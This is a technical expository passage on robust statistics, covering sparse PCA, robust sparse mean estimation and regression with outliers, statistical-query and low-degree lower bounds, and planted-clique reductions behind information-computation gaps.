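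For PCA, treating XXᵀ − I as the data would bring the logarithm back, because its entries are heavy-tailed products, like yX in regression. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead start from a rough estimate w of v, also a unit vector, and estimate only the part of v that is perpendicular to w, which they call v̄. If w points slightly away from v, the inliers with a large value of w·X also tend to be displaced along v̄. More precisely, among inliers with w·X = a, the component of X perpendicular to w is Gaussian with mean

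ρ(w·v)a / (1 + ρ(w·v)²) × v̄,

and its covariance is close to the identity because v̄ is short. For example, with ρ = 1, a = 1 and w·v close to 1, the mean is about v̄/2, so the algorithm estimates this mean and doubles it. The remaining unknown, w·v, follows from the variance of w·X, which is 1 + ρ(w·v)².

No sample has w·X exactly equal to a, so the algorithm uses all samples in a short interval around a. It chooses a at random so the adversary cannot aim the outliers at that interval. The method requires ρ to be below 1 and above order ε log(1/ε). Within that range, it is the first polynomial-time algorithm with error of order ε/ρ even for non-sparse v.

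Sparse regression needs less new work, because the 2023 regression algorithm already estimates a Gaussian mean proportional to β. This mean is k-sparse when β is, so the sparse mean estimator can replace the non-sparse one. This approach requires ‖β‖ to be at most of order σ. For a larger ‖β‖, one can first run an earlier sparse regression algorithm and work on the residuals, but the required sample size then grows with the logarithm of ‖β‖/(εσ).

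### Unknown covariance, heavy tails and faster algorithms

The mean estimators above assume that the inliers' covariance is known. In *Robust Sparse Mean Estimation via Sum of Squares* (2022), Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues gave an algorithm for Gaussians with unknown covariance. It uses about k⁴/ε² samples and achieves an error of order ε, up to logarithmic factors and scaled by the largest standard deviation in any direction. They also gave statistical query evidence that efficient algorithms need about k⁴ samples to get the error below order √ε.

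For heavy-tailed inliers, with bounded covariance and bounded fourth moments in each coordinate, the best possible error is of order √ε. Diakonikolas, Kane, Jasper Lee and Ankit Pensia achieved this error in 2022 with a number of samples that grows as k².

Outside the Gaussian case, several of these estimators still relied on the 2017 convex program, which general-purpose solvers take time of order d⁴ or more to solve. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reduced the running time to d² multiplied by k^(O(log k)) and factors depending on ε. Because k^(O(log k)) grows faster than any polynomial in k, the method is meant for very sparse problems.

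Their algorithm finds small sets of coordinates on which to solve the convex program. It links two coordinates if their covariance is at least of order 1/k in absolute value. Weaker covariances add little to the variance along any k-sparse direction, so if such a direction has large variance, some direction using only a linked group of its coordinates must have nearly as much. To find the group, the algorithm takes the roughly k² largest entries in each coordinate's row of the covariance matrix. If these entries leave out a link, they are all at least as large as the missing entry, and together they give a sparse direction with large variance. Otherwise, they include every link, and the algorithm can find the group by following links from each coordinate.

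Iakovidis and Pensia prove that following links for about log k steps is enough. Stopping after L steps reduces the factor in the running time to k^(O(L)), but for light-tailed data with identity covariance it multiplies the error bound by k^(1/(4L)). With k = 100 and L = 5, the bound grows by 26%. They also give a version whose running time grows more slowly than d², but it needs more samples. For heavy-tailed data, even the d² version needs about k⁴ samples instead of k², because the directions it finds can have about k² non-zero coordinates.

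The same paper corrects an error in earlier work on subgaussian data, whose tails are at least as light as a Gaussian's in every direction. The proof that the convex program works requires the inliers' sample covariance to give nearly the right value for all the matrices in the program at once. Earlier papers, including one that Diakonikolas co-wrote in 2022, derived this from the Hanson–Wright inequality, which does not hold for all subgaussian distributions. The Gaussian results were unaffected, but the claims for general subgaussian data had no valid proof. Iakovidis and Pensia proved the missing bound using a 2026 result in probability theory. This gave the first valid proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate a sparse mean from subgaussian data with identity covariance, with error of order ε up to logarithmic factors and a sample size polynomial in k, log d and 1/ε.

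## Why efficient algorithms seem to need more data

For two of these problems, efficient algorithms use many more samples than the problem requires. Ignoring logarithms and the dependence on ε, regression with unknown covariance needs about d samples, but the efficient 2018 algorithm uses about d². Estimating a k-sparse mean needs about k samples, but efficient algorithms use about k². With d = 1,000 and k = 100, these information-computation gaps are factors of 1,000 for regression and 100 for the sparse mean.

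Nobody can yet prove that every efficient algorithm needs the extra data, since such a proof would show that P differs from NP. The evidence consists of lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms and of reductions from other problems that seem hard.

### Hiding the regression vector

In their 2018 regression paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a statistical query (SQ) lower bound by constructing data in which β is almost impossible to detect. To estimate β, an algorithm must find its direction, v. Suppose the labels have variance 1 and the covariance of X differs from the identity only along v. Then, among inliers with label y, X is a standard Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to v, and along v it has a mean μ proportional to y and to the length of β.

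A Huber adversary can add outliers at each label so that the distribution along v resembles a standard Gaussian too:

1. To cancel the mean, outliers that make up a fraction δ of the points must lie at an average distance of about μ/δ on the other side of zero.
2. These outliers add at least μ²/δ to the variance along v. If the algorithm knew that the inliers had variance 1, this excess would reveal v. But the covariance is unknown, so the inliers' own variance along v can be smaller. In the paper it is 2/3, which leaves 1/3 for the outliers, so δ must be at least about 3μ².
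3. Outliers on one side only would make the distribution skewed. Putting a few on the inliers' side as well brings the third moment to zero and raises δ to about 9μ².

For μ = 0.1, this construction makes 7.7% of the points outliers. Eight ninths of them lie around −1.8 and the rest around 3.6.

The mean μ is about two thirds of ‖β‖y, and y² averages 1, so the share of outliers over all labels is about 4‖β‖². With ε = 0.01, an adversary can hide a β of length 0.05, although unlimited computation could bring the error down to about 0.01. In general, the hidden length is of order √ε and the best possible error is of order ε. The written proof uses cruder estimates and takes β no longer than √ε/40, which is 0.0025 here. It shows how the error scales with ε rather than establishing a concrete error at ε = 0.01.

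### From matched moments to sample size

The lowest-order moment that could reveal v is now the fourth, and detecting a difference there takes much more data. Diakonikolas and colleagues had worked out how much in their 2017 paper on SQ lower bounds. They place the same one-dimensional distribution along different unit vectors v and v′, with a standard Gaussian in all orthogonal directions. If this distribution matches the first m moments of a standard Gaussian, the correlation between the two resulting distributions is at most proportional to |v·v′|^(m+1).

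In d dimensions, two random directions have an inner product of about 1/√d. With three matched moments, the correlation is about 1/d². A query whose tolerance is much larger than 1/d, the square root of that correlation, can rule out only a tiny share of the possible directions. So an SQ algorithm must either make exponentially many queries or use a tolerance of about 1/d, which corresponds to d² samples. An exhaustive search can succeed with about d samples because it makes exponentially many queries.

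For sparse problems, let v have k non-zero entries of equal size. If d is at least 8k², two random choices of v seldom share more than one coordinate, so their inner product is at most about 1/k. The same calculation then gives the following sample sizes, without constants and the dependence on ε:

| Problem | Matched moments | Inner product | Samples for SQ algorithms | Samples in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
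| Regression, known covariance | 1 | 1/√d | d | d |
| Regression, unknown covariance | 3 | 1/√d | d² | d |
| Sparse mean, known covariance | 1 | 1/k | k² | k log d |
| Sparse mean, unknown covariance | 3 | 1/k | k⁴ | k log d |

When the covariance is known, the adversary can cancel the mean but can't hide the excess variance. Canceling the mean is enough to create a gap between the data efficient algorithms seem to need and the data needed with unlimited computation for sparse mean estimation, but not for ordinary regression.

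The formal regression bound applies to every SQ algorithm that achieves error of smaller order than √ε whenever σ is at most 1 and the covariates' variance is between 1/2 and 1 in every direction. For any small constant c, such an algorithm must either make a number of queries exponential in d^c, up to polynomial factors, or use a tolerance that corresponds to d^(2−4c)/e^(O(1/ε)) samples. The covariance matrix has condition number at most 2, so the difficulty does not come from directions in which the covariates hardly vary.

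The factor e^(O(1/ε)) severely limits this result. It arises because the outliers lie about 1/√ε standard deviations out, where a Gaussian has almost no density. If the factor were exactly e^(1/ε), then for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1 it would reduce the d² bound from 100 million samples to about 4,500, fewer than d. At ε = 0.01, the factor would be about 10⁴³. The bound is informative only when ε is at least of order 1/log d, so it applies when d grows and ε stays nearly fixed.

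The 2017 bound for sparse means applies when the mean has length 1 and the corruption rate is k^(−c/4), for any c between 0 and 1. To get within 1/2 of the mean, an SQ algorithm needs either d^(Ω(ck^c)) queries or a tolerance that corresponds to k^(2−3c) samples. On clean data, an algorithm can reach this accuracy with about k log d samples by computing the sample mean and keeping its k largest coordinates. The gap therefore comes from the outliers, and Huber contamination is enough to create it.

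An adversary who can also delete inliers can match more moments, because deletions can offset the variance that outliers add. Diakonikolas and colleagues used this to rule out polynomial-time SQ algorithms that estimate a Gaussian mean with error of order ε. They showed that the running time must be at least d raised to a power of order log(1/ε)^(1/4), and gave an algorithm whose exponent is of order log(1/ε)^(1/2).

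### Regression with fewer than d² samples

The SQ bound does not rule out an efficient algorithm with error of order σ√ε and about d samples. Adil and colleagues give one with error σ√(εκ) from about d/ε⁴ samples, as long as εκ is below some constant. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, it needs 100 million samples, compared with 10 billion for the 2018 method, again ignoring constants. However, its error is larger. With ε = 0.01 and κ = 10, the error is about 0.32σ instead of 0.05σ.

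Arun Jambulapati, Jerry Li, Tselil Schramm and Kevin Tian introduced the algorithm in 2021. It alternates between refitting β and filtering outliers. Their analysis required about d²/ε³ samples to ensure that, for every direction u, the average of (X·u)²XXᵀ over the inliers stays bounded after a fraction ε² of the points is removed. Checking every direction means checking exponentially many in d, so the probability of failure in any one of them must be below about e^(−d). The 2021 argument gave e^(−n/d) for n samples, so n had to be at least d². For Gaussian covariates, the component of X along u is independent of the components perpendicular to it. Adil and colleagues use this to reduce the failure probability to about e^(−ε²n), so a sample size proportional to d is enough.

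They also prove that efficient SQ algorithms cannot improve on the error √(εκ) without queries that correspond to about d²/(√κ·e^(O(1/ε))) samples. The construction puts β along a direction in which the covariates have variance 1/κ. Given y, the mean of X is proportional to Σβ, where Σ is the covariance, so a small variance reduces β's effect on that mean. The adversary can then hide a β of length κ√ε, which changes the predictions by √(εκ). Like the 2018 bound, this is informative only for ε above about 1/log d.

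For larger εκ, their evidence comes from low-degree polynomial tests. A test's advantage is the difference between the polynomial's averages under the two hypotheses, measured in standard deviations under the first. The low-degree conjecture, which Samuel Hopkins formulated in 2018, is that if no polynomial of degree up to a power of log n has a substantial advantage, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the hypotheses apart. Low-degree bounds often capture the dependence on ε more precisely than SQ bounds do.

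Under the first hypothesis in the test, covariates and labels are independent. Under the second, they follow a regression model, but outliers with the opposite correlation cancel the relationship between them. Outliers can do this and also restore the variance along v to 1 only if εκ is at least 1−ε, which is roughly where the algorithm's guarantee ends. In that range, low-degree tests need about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) samples to tell the two cases apart. This suggests that efficient regression algorithms need about that many samples to do much better than always guessing β = 0. For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and κ = 50, that is about 250,000 samples.

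The 2018 method avoids the dependence on κ by rescaling the covariates first, and this rescaling takes fewer than d² samples if a rough estimate of the covariance is enough. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) shows how to estimate a Gaussian covariance to within 10% in every direction from about ε²d² samples, or about d if that is larger. The best earlier efficient algorithm needed about εd². For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.063, ε²d² is about 400,000 and εd² is 6.3 million, while d² is 100 million.

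Their algorithm has to verify that no small group of inliers accounts for much of the variance in any direction. Any small group in the data that accounts for more must then contain outliers. Checking every group is infeasible, so the algorithm computes an upper bound on this variance with sum-of-squares programs, a hierarchy of increasingly large convex programs. More precisely, it needs ε²d^(2+2a) + d^(1+a) samples, up to logarithmic factors, for any constant a > 0, and runs in time n^(O(1/a)). At a = 0.1, the 400,000 samples become 2.5 million and the running time is n to a power of order 10, so the result is mainly theoretical.

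Rescaling with this estimate makes the condition number at most about 1.2, and existing algorithms then achieve error of order σ√ε. Achieving the 2018 method's smaller error still requires d²/ε² samples.

Low-degree bounds suggest that ε²d² samples is close to optimal for estimating the covariance to constant accuracy. This gap shrinks with ε and vanishes at about ε = 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. In regression, the corresponding question is open for κ below √d. For example, with the same d, ε = 0.1 and κ = 50, rescaling takes about a million samples, four times the lower bound. Adil and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that matches the bound.

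### Reductions from planted clique

In 2020, Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler gave a different kind of evidence for the sparse gap. They showed that an efficient algorithm for robust sparse mean estimation that used far fewer than k² samples would solve a variant of the planted clique problem.

The original problem starts with a random graph on N vertices, in which each pair is connected with probability 1/2. The task is to detect whether someone has picked K vertices and connected them all to one another. The largest clique in a random graph has only about 2 log₂ N vertices, so an exhaustive search can detect any planted clique clearly larger than that. The known efficient algorithms need K to be of order √N. For a million vertices, the two thresholds are about 40 and 1,000.

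In Brennan and Bresler's variant, the algorithm also receives a hint about the clique's location, such as a division of the vertices into K groups that each contain exactly one clique vertex. They assume that such hints do not let an algorithm detect much smaller cliques, and they obtain a similar result for robust sparse regression. Sparse PCA has such a gap even without outliers, if ordinary planted clique is hard.

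These reductions apply to all efficient algorithms, but they depend on the unproved assumption that planted clique is hard. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026) still lists planted clique among the problems that no known polynomial-time algorithm solves in the range where a solution is possible in principle. If someone found such an algorithm, the reductions would no longer show that efficient algorithms need more data, but the SQ bounds would still hold.

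### Algorithms outside the SQ and low-degree classes

Some efficient algorithms do not fit the SQ model. In 2022, Diakonikolas and Kane showed that lattice basis reduction, a method for finding small integer relations among real numbers, solves some hidden-direction problems with about d samples, even though SQ bounds suggest these problems are hard. The method works when the data take values on a grid along v. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation whose coefficients are easy to compute. The points' grid positions along v are small integers that satisfy the same relation, so the method can recover them.

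A little random noise destroys such exact relations. The inliers have variance 2/3 along v in the regression construction and variance 1 in the sparse mean problem, so neither distribution has a grid that the method could use.

Jia and Vijayaraghavan found a case where the low-degree method fails even with noise. Under their first hypothesis, every point is Gaussian with its own random scale. Under the second, a small fraction of points lies exactly at zero. For suitable distributions, no polynomial test has more than a bounded advantage, even if its degree grows as a power of the dimension. Yet an algorithm can tell the hypotheses apart by looking for points at zero. In 10,000 dimensions, with 1% of the points at zero, about 920 samples contain nine such points on average. A variant of the algorithm still works when these points are slightly displaced.

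Such algorithms look for several points in a region where almost none would fall under the first hypothesis, and low-degree polynomials do not seem to capture this. But in the constructions behind the regression and sparse mean gaps, the outliers look Gaussian in every direction except one, so they don't gather near a point or a low-dimensional subspace. Jia and Vijayaraghavan draw the same contrast and say researchers believe that finding a single hidden direction is hard.

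Their example therefore refutes neither gap, but it makes the low-degree conjecture a less reliable general guide. Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari had already found a counterexample to one version of the conjecture in 2025, using error-correcting codes. This doubt matters more for regression than for sparse means, because planted clique reductions also support the gap for sparse means. For regression with unknown covariance, the 2018 and 2026 papers give only SQ and low-degree bounds.
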